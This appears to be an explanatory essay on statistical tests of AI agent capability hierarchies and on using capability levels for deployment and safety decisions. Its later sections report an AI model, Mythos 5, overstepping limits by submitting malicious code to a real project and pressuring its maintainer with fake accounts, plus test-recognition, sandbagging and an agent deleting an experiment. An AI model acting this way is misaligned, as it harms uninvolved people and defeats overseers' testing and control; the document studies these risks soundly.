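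A direct test for agents would start with four copies of a model that is poor at tool use. One copy would train only on single lookups, another only on long workflows, and the other two on both in opposite orders, all with the same amount of computing. The researchers would then measure each ability separately, with a person entering the tool calls during the planning test. If the copy trained only on workflows learned to plan while its tool calls remained poor, tool use would not be a prerequisite for planning. If it became good at both, developers could skip separate training in tool use, but researchers still wouldn't know whether planning depends on it.

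## Statistical tests of whether abilities form an order

Looking for an order in test results is cheaper than training several copies of a model to compare them. Researchers take a table of which systems passed which tasks, write down competing formulas for how abilities might have produced those results, and see which formula fits best.

Most of this work uses item response theory, which estimates the abilities of the systems and the difficulties of the tasks together. Its simplest form is Rasch's formula for a system of ability $\theta$ and a task of difficulty $\beta$, which in shorter notation is

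$$P = \sigma(\theta-\beta), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes the task half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% of the time if it is one unit lower.

The formula includes only one ability, so it can't describe a hierarchy of five. To include more, researchers have to decide how abilities combine.

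### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

One option is to add the abilities together before comparing them with the difficulty. Another is to work out a separate chance of success for each ability and multiply the chances:

$$P_{\text{add}} = \sigma(\theta_1+\theta_2-\beta) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{multiply}} = \sigma(\theta_1-\beta_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2-\beta_2)$$

When abilities add, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. When chances multiply, the task requires both.

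Suppose an agent has a tool-use ability of 3 and a planning ability of −1, and all the difficulties are 0. Adding the abilities gives a total of 2 and a success rate of 0.88. Multiplying the separate success rates for the two abilities gives 0.95 × 0.27, or 0.26. Which ability a developer should improve also depends on the formula.

| Change to the agent | Success if abilities add | Success if chances multiply |
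|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Tool use rises from 3 to 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Planning rises from −1 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Both patterns seem to occur in real tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery from its made-up email address in CoreCraft is an example of one ability compensating for another. But an agent that can't call the refund tool can't complete a task that requires issuing a refund, however well it plans.

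A prerequisite order implies something like the multiplying formula. If an agent can't plan without using tools, it needs both abilities to pass a planning task. But the formula treats the two abilities alike, so a good fit doesn't show that either depends on the other. For example, translating a Hungarian contract into Japanese requires both languages, but a translator can learn either one first.

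To get an order, we have to add a claim about which combinations of abilities exist, for example that no system plans well but uses tools badly. Such a claim is hard to check with tasks that need both abilities. Suppose two agents have a tool-use ability of −3, but one has a planning ability of 3 and the other −3. If the difficulties are all 0, the good planner passes 4.5% of tasks and the bad planner 0.2%. On a test of 20 tasks, the good planner has a 40% chance of passing none, so an evaluator could easily conclude that neither agent can plan.

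### Two planning abilities in small models

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these formulas using 1,040 planning questions about simple worlds with fixed rules. Some questions ask which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or which step of a plan fails first. Others ask what could ever happen, such as which action will never be possible.

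The tests covered three families of small open-weight models, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, none with more than 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, reasoned before answering, or worked in an agent harness where they could keep notes in files. The best-fitting formula included two abilities and multiplied the chances of success for each.

Huang and colleagues call one of these abilities operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is structural enumeration, which means working out what is possible across all the sequences of actions an agent could take.

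In one structural question, a model had to name an action that could never become possible in a world of packages, airports and aeroplanes. One correct answer was unloading a package from a plane at a location with no airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had wrongly inferred which locations were airports from the plane's starting position.

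The next table shows how the estimated abilities changed with model size and with the way the model worked. The last two rows show changes relative to answering directly.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning first | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Keeping notes in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Of the two abilities, only operational reasoning improved with model size and longer reasoning. Both belong to planning, the second level of Surge AI's hierarchy, so abilities within a single level may not improve together.

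An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this split. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of what was possible in each world, and its accuracy on questions about which facts could ever become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%. The verified list raised the model's estimated structural ability without clearly changing its operational ability. This is better evidence than a good statistical fit that the two abilities are separate, because the researchers changed one of them directly.

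The larger models were much better at operational reasoning but no better at structural enumeration, so improving at operational reasoning doesn't seem to require improving at structural enumeration. Structural enumeration may still depend on operational reasoning. Even the strongest models failed nearly all of the hardest structural questions, so the study has no clear example of a model that is good at structural enumeration but bad at operational reasoning.

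The form of the question also affects the results. When models reasoned before answering, they could name an action that would never become possible only 2.8% of the time, but they picked the right one from four options 69% of the time. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions could miss this weakness almost entirely.

### How well the two-ability formula fits

The statistical case for two jointly required abilities is fairly weak. Huang and colleagues chose between formulas partly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises every extra quantity a formula estimates. Lower scores are better. The formula that multiplies the chances for two abilities scored 21,407.8, and the formula with one ability scored 21,459.5.

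The 52-point gap depends on the sample size used to calculate the penalty, so it is less convincing than a gap that large would normally be. The published figures imply a sample size of 9, apparently the number of models in this comparison. Each model worked in three ways, giving 27 sets of answers. Using 27 as the sample size would favour the one-ability formula by more than 1,100 points. The Akaike information criterion, a related measure that ignores sample size, still favours two abilities by 267 points.

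A more direct check is how well each formula predicts answers that the researchers held back. The formula with one ability predicted 84.7% of them correctly, and the one that multiplies the chances from two abilities predicted 86.1%. Formulas with three and four abilities did slightly better, at 86.2% and 86.3%. These results suggest that there is more than one planning ability, but they don't establish that there are exactly two.

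We learn even less from the comparison with the adding formula, because Huang and colleagues gave both abilities the same weight on every question. Two abilities that always count equally behave like a single ability equal to their sum, so the adding formula had almost no chance of beating the one-ability version, whatever the data. A fairer version would let some questions depend mainly on one ability and others mainly on the other. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether these questions require both abilities or whether strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other.

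Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, and they note that larger models might have structural abilities that the tested models lack. The benchmark's questions were also divided into eight types in advance, which may have influenced the abilities the analysis found.

### A dial between averaging and the weakest link

Researchers don't have to choose between complete offsetting and a strict joint requirement. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula with a single setting, $\tau$, that moves between the two. For each ability $k$ that a question needs, they calculate a margin $m_k$, which is the system's ability minus the level that the question demands. They then combine the $K$ margins:

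$$z = \alpha-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_k}\right) \qquad\qquad P=\sigma(z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant that adjusts the overall success rate. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins, so strengths offset weaknesses. When $\tau$ is very large, only the smallest margin counts. The table applies the formula to the agent with abilities of 3 and −1, setting $\alpha$ and both demands to 0.

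| Setting of $\tau$ | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00, the average | 73% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.65 | 34% |
| Very large | −1.00, the weakest ability | 27% |

If researchers could estimate $\tau$ from real results, they would learn how far strong abilities make up for weak ones. Prunty and colleagues instead chose its value using simulations. They simulated 20 agents with known abilities, generated answers using several values of $\tau$, and checked how well their method recovered the abilities in each case. They chose 1 because it gave the best result for the ability that was hardest to recover.

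This shows that the method can work if $\tau$ is 1, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that real tasks behave that way. They collected six AI systems' answers to more than 19,000 questions, so a natural next step would be to test which value of $\tau$ best predicts held-out answers.

Hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once, which is a more basic problem. If nearly every question that needs planning also needs working memory, for example, no formula can be used to reliably determine which one a system lacks. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities and had two language models rate how much each question required each ability. They dropped two abilities because the raters didn't agree on them, then merged the other 16 into eight because the same questions often needed the same abilities.

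All six systems had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. These profiles can't rank the abilities by difficulty, because the researchers defined the demand levels separately for each ability, and level 4 in planning may not be as hard as level 4 in social cognition. The profiles therefore don't show that planning is harder than social understanding, a result that would fit badly with Surge AI's placement of common sense at the top. The questions were also mostly text, and the systems answered them without an agent's tools.

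### Predicting agents' scores from ordinary questions

Running an agent benchmark can be slow and costly. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19 per task, or roughly $600 for all 500 software problems. They therefore tried to predict models' scores on agent benchmarks from ordinary questions that need no tools or harness.

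They started with 19 existing tests of skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected 100 questions from these tests, mainly ones on which better agents tended to do better, and fitted a formula to predict a model's benchmark score from its results on those questions. To check the method, they left out each of 14 models in turn, selected the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

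| Agent benchmark | Average error | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 90% |

The average error was 3.8 points, which is accurate enough to help a developer compare many versions of a model before paying for a full test. The error on SWE-bench Verified was small, but probably partly because the models had similar scores. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61, so the predictions captured only a little over a third of the variation between models.

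Simple questions can predict performance on a complicated task without testing anything the task requires, so this success doesn't necessarily support a hierarchy. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict scores on it involved images, and many were visual puzzles. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated strong models well, whereas most of the models could already answer the coding questions.

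A single general factor could produce the same result. Among children, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, more training or a larger model might improve performance on both visual puzzles and bug fixing, so each would predict the other even though neither depends on the other.

The predictions could be equally good whether tool use is a prerequisite for planning or strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. Testing models that are good at one ability and bad at another could distinguish these possibilities, but their scores are also the hardest to predict. Song and colleagues warn that prediction errors may be larger for models that differ substantially from the 14 they used.

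### Separating the model from the harness

Before comparing abilities, an evaluator also needs to know how much of a result comes from the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one number for its model, $\theta_m$, and another for its harness, $\theta_s$:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta)$$

Suppose a model with an ability of 1.5 attempts a task of difficulty 1. It should succeed 73% of the time in a harness with an ability of 0.5, and 50% of the time in a harness with an ability of −0.5.

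Ge and colleagues tested this on coding benchmarks by predicting results for model-harness pairs missing from their data, though each model and each harness appeared in other pairs. They measured accuracy as the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

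They also tried other ways of combining the two numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, adding them scored 0.939 at predicting individual results that they had held back, while using only the larger number or only the smaller one scored 0.937. Using the larger number implies that a good harness can make up for a weak model, while using the smaller one implies the opposite, that the weaker part always limits the agent.

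The rules do about equally well because much of the prediction comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In the test on new pairs, a method that used only each task's average success rate scored 0.852. Unless the data include agents that are strong in one respect and weak in another, very different formulas can make nearly the same predictions, so comparing how well they fit may not reveal an order among abilities.

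Ge and colleagues warn that the separation may stop working as developers train more models for particular harnesses. A model might then do well in its own harness and badly in another that suits most models, so no single number could describe either harness.

### Knowledge and reasoning in AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of separate abilities, because the researchers first measured knowledge and reasoning, then used those measurements to explain agents' success. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in eight areas of science, with tasks that included simulating molecules, identifying dissolved metals, and planning how to make a chemical from available ingredients.

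For each area, the researchers wrote some questions to test the necessary facts and others to test the necessary reasoning. They used item response theory to turn the answers into two ability scores for each model in each area. They then fitted a formula to predict agents' success from these scores, the task, the harness and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions.

Reasoning accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the formula explained, and the harness for 1.5%. Knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%, so knowledge seems to have added little. However, the researchers had only three models and no separate score for tool use. If the model that reasoned best was also best at using tools, the share attributed to reasoning would include the effects of both.

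The 1.5% figure for the harness is also misleading. None of the eight formulas the researchers compared let the harness's effect differ between models, so the figure is an average that hides a very large effect on one of them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% at placing molecules on surfaces with a harness that had it write its reasoning and actions as ordinary text, but 100% with one that used structured tool calls. On the simplest chemical-planning tasks, its score rose from 5% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% with both harnesses on the surface tasks, and 85% and 88% on the chemical-planning tasks.

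All eight formulas also add the effects of knowledge and reasoning, so the study can't show whether success requires both. Its chemical-planning results give some reason to think it doesn't. Two of the three models did so badly on the factual questions that the researchers describe them as effectively lacking the necessary knowledge. Yet with structured tool calls, all three scored at least 78% on the simplest tasks. Good reasoning may have made up for the missing knowledge, or the tools, which included a searchable catalogue of chemical reactions, may have supplied it.

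The researchers also divided tasks into smaller parts. Average success was highest for retrieving information, followed by carrying out a procedure, reasoning, and checking results. This looks like a difficulty order with something like tool use at the bottom, though the decline could come partly from how the tasks were built. Later parts often used the results of earlier ones, so an agent might have failed a check because of a problem during retrieval.

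### What a direct test of the five levels would need

None of these studies directly tests Surge AI's order, because they measure other abilities. A direct test would need to measure each level separately, with evaluators supplying whatever the other levels would normally provide. For the shop's refund agent, the measures might look like this.

| Level | What the agent must do | What the evaluators supply |
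|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Turn a stated step into a correct call | The step and all the values it needs |
| Planning | Decide which steps to take | A person who enters the calls |
| Adaptability | Change course after a search wrongly finds nothing | The original plan and a person who enters the calls |
| Groundedness | State the price and delivery date correctly | The order record |
| Common sense | Work out whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement | The customer's message |

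Each level would need many items, from easy to hard, so that an evaluator could estimate an ability instead of recording one pass or failure. The same systems would also need to attempt the planning, adaptability, groundedness and common-sense items without this help. Comparing the two sets of results would distinguish the demands of planning from those of the test itself.

The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of questions. Some of the systems must be bad at tool calls, as in a training experiment, so the evaluators would need older and smaller models. Ideally, they would also include some with deliberately uneven training, such as a model that reasons well but was never trained on tool calls. They would have to run every system in the same harness and repeat each item, since one chance failure could make a capable system look like an exception to the order.

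For each pair of levels, the evaluators would look for systems that failed the lower level but passed the higher one. With five levels, there are ten pairs to check. If 59 systems failed tool use and none of them passed planning, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such systems can plan. This assumes that the systems are independent, so 59 versions of the same model wouldn't be enough. The systems might also have failed planning because they were weak at everything. To check this, the evaluators could compare systems with similar scores for groundedness and common sense but different scores for tool use.

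Evaluators would also need tasks that combine two levels in different proportions, such as hard planning with easy tool calls and the reverse. They could then give each ability its own weight on each task, which would allow a fair comparison between statistical models that add the two abilities and those that multiply them. Even if multiplying clearly fit the results better, this would show only that the tasks need both abilities. Researchers would still need a training experiment to find out whether one ability depends on the other.

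The cost doesn't seem prohibitive. With 40 items at each level and five attempts at each item, each system would make 1,000 attempts, or 150,000 for 150 systems. In Song and colleagues' estimates, most ordinary test questions cost less than two cents each for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, model use for the assisted tests would cost at most about $3,000. Paying people to enter the tool calls and finding enough systems with uneven abilities would probably be harder.

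## Using levels to decide what an agent may do

A shop deciding whether to trust an agent to issue refunds could check the agent's measured ability level, but most companies don't have such a measurement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in regular use or in pilots. Fifteen had no fixed set of test tasks and relied instead on comparing versions with live users, collecting feedback and monitoring the agents at work.

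### How far deployed agents go alone

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot. Sixty answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. With only 60 answers, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers recruited people through AI events, an online course and professional networks, so the sample may not represent the industry.

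Most of the interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the order. Another agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the software. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

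The study ended in November 2025, so companies may have loosened these limits since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that a few months later, the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, still lasted only about 45 seconds. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops. But the longest turns were getting longer. The length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

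Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls without access to any checks that customers carried out later, so human involvement may be higher.

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Hours of use don't measure how much autonomy an agent has, because a user who spends that long with it may still approve every action.

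### Why the runs are short

If companies stop their agents after ten steps because the agents would otherwise fail, short runs are a rough sign of limited ability. Pan and colleagues' interviews partly support that explanation. Teams said they limited steps because of complicated problems, unpredictable planning and the need for quick responses. In the survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. A short limit can make an imperfect agent useful because small errors add up over a long run. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten in a row about 90% of the time.

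Cost is a poor explanation for why companies keep agents' runs short. The interviewed teams said that running a model costs a negligible amount compared with paying the experts it helps. Frequent checks also take up those experts' time, so companies trying to save money should allow longer runs.

Liability is harder to rule out. Agents that dealt with outside customers had particularly restricted workflows, often with mandatory approval at critical steps. Several teams started with their own employees because mistakes there did less harm. A company would have good reason to supervise an agent more closely with customers than with employees, even if it were equally accurate with both.

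How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests and wrongly grants 1% of them. If the payment code caps each refund at $100, the shop loses at most $10,000, which may be less than it would pay staff to check every request. If the same agent could permanently delete customers' accounts, and 1% of its deletions were mistakes, the shop would probably want a person to approve each one, even though the agent's ability level is the same.

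How much autonomy users give an agent also seems to depend on habit. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many seem to have switched from checking each action to watching for trouble.

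Everyone in this comparison used the same product, so the agent's ability can't easily explain the whole difference. But people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, and those who got that far may have had a better model by then.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the steady growth of the longest turns, which didn't jump with each new model, and compares turns of about 42 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. The model fails half of the tasks at that horizon, and its 80% horizon would be only about an hour by METR's usual ratio. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it earns more when customers use its agents more.

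An overhang seems plausible for coding, where tests catch many mistakes. In the companies that Pan and colleagues studied, runs were probably short mainly because the agents had limited reliability, and how much reliability was enough depended on how serious a mistake would be. Because many things affect the number of steps, it would be a mistake to infer an agent's level from how long its owner lets it run.

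### Thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy

AI developers also use capability levels to decide what precautions a model needs against catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two, summarised below, concern AI systems that could sabotage important work and AI systems that could automate research.

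| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | People rely heavily on the AI, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has some capacity for autonomous action and deception, so it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically |
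| Evidence | Tests of capabilities and behaviour, and a review of how well monitoring works | A judgement about replacing staff, or a doubled rate of progress that AI plausibly did much to cause |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Publish its assessment of the models, the monitoring and the risk | Keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test alignment systematically, strengthen security, and get an outside review |

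"Doubled" here means that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times more effective.

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may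 be right, but a threshold now gives less assurance about what the company will do.

### Whether the research threshold has been crossed

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

By November, outside reviewers were less sure that Anthropic's models were still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast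 (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has already been crossed.

METR's central estimate is at the threshold, and its range extends well above and below it. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's definition compares current progress with progress before AI contributed significantly to the research. If AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, the proper baseline is slower and the acceleration is greater than METR's comparison suggests.

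### What a finer ladder could add

Surge AI's five levels are meant to show what an agent does badly, while Anthropic's thresholds identify when a model could contribute to a particular kind of catastrophe. An agent could improve from planning to adaptability without becoming noticeably more dangerous. It could also be very good at breaking into computers but still fail at the top of the hierarchy because it misreads customers' requests.

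The misalignment threshold depends on a system's ability, how much people rely on it, and what it can access. The same model might cross the threshold as a research agent inside an AI company but not as a support agent in a shop.

A finer ladder could still give early warning. A developer can observe a doubling of AI progress only once it is happening. Tests of smaller research abilities, such as finding a bug in a training run or designing an experiment, could show that a model was getting close. Anthropic's policy allows for this, since it says earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

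A prerequisite order would be even more useful for safety. If no model could carry out a long deception without being able to plan, a developer could rule out such deception by showing that the model couldn't plan. A difficulty order doesn't support that conclusion because it allows exceptions, and a single exception could do serious harm.

Developers can sometimes make a narrower version of this argument without a general ranking of capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to the summer, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If lasting sabotage requires going unnoticed, a model that can't hide its actions is unlikely to succeed at it. This reasoning depends on what sabotage requires, not on where concealment would rank among other abilities.

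### Able to judge, but attacking anyway

The main objection to basing these decisions on a capability ladder is that it measures what a system can do, not what it will do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this distinction between capability tests and alignment tests. It describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as a significantly harder scientific problem. UK AISI had a serious incident of its own in July 2026.

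The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, on a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

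The model may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, which would make this a failure of groundedness or common sense. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

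As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every observed run. When the prompt also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An evaluator who tested common sense by asking questions would therefore have given Mythos 5 credit for understanding the situation. It could make the right judgement when asked, but didn't reliably act on it during a long task. Its reasoning during attacks often included poor excuses. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use such files.

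Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Models can also differ greatly in how often they start such an attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Some of the gap could reflect ability, since a weaker model may not think of the attack or know how to begin it. A useful comparison would first ask every model to carry out the same attack in a closed simulation, then test which ones attempt it without being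 asked.

Results from one kind of temptation may not carry over to another. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models, including two from Anthropic, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of what a model will do are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found no attacks by the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in their replays of the incident. They think the improvement may be partly because the model more often reasons that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the findings.

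Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. It then misbehaves in 5% of tests overall. If it meets similar situations in ordinary use and never suspects a test, it will misbehave in 50% of them.

Mythos 5 often justified attacking by saying that the people it targeted were simulated, so believing that nothing was real may also have made it more willing to do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model knew the test wasn't real, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even during real use.

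Measurements of ability have the same weakness. A model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic discusses in its risk report the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A sandbagging agent would rank low on a capability ladder, and a company that matched its controls to the ladder would watch it less closely.

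### How much comfort limited ability gives

Even so, ability limits the harm an agent can do. An agent that can't write working malicious code can't attack anyone with it, whatever it is inclined to do. Safety arguments currently depend heavily on such limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

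The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although the reviewers say they made no redactions and didn't change their conclusions.

An argument that an agent is safe because its abilities are limited goes out of date quickly. The review concerned models as of July 2026, and at METR's estimated rate, time horizons would have more than doubled by early December. According to Anthropic's policy, the case for safety may at first rely heavily on limited capabilities, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will likely also need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

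The argument also needs different evidence from what most benchmarks provide. A pass shows that an agent can do a task, but an agent may fail a task it can do because it had a poor harness, bad luck or a reason to fail. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds needs it to succeed every time, but a developer worried about sabotage needs to know whether it could succeed even once.

Suppose an agent would succeed at some harmful task in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. In a test with 20 attempts, it would have an 82% chance of failing every time and appearing unable to do the task. Over 1,000 real attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. People monitoring the agent could stop it after an early failure, but only if they noticed the failure and acted.

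Limited ability also protects less against ordinary damage than against catastrophes. The agent that deleted a long-running experiment to free up disk space needed only one simple command. Restricting what an agent can delete would prevent this, however capable the agent is.

A low level is therefore a good reason to deny an agent permission for a task that needs the missing ability, but a high level isn't enough to justify granting permission. Companies also need evidence of how the agent behaves in actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only after a 24-hour review, during monitored use inside Anthropic. The paper argues for relying less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions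 about whether to continue.

The shop could start by having its agent draft refunds for staff to approve. If the drafts were good, it could let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, then up to $100, with staff checking a random sample each week. Even a long record of correct $20 refunds would be weak evidence that the agent could handle a disputed $2,000 order, where it might run into a refund cap, a missing record or an angry customer for the first time.
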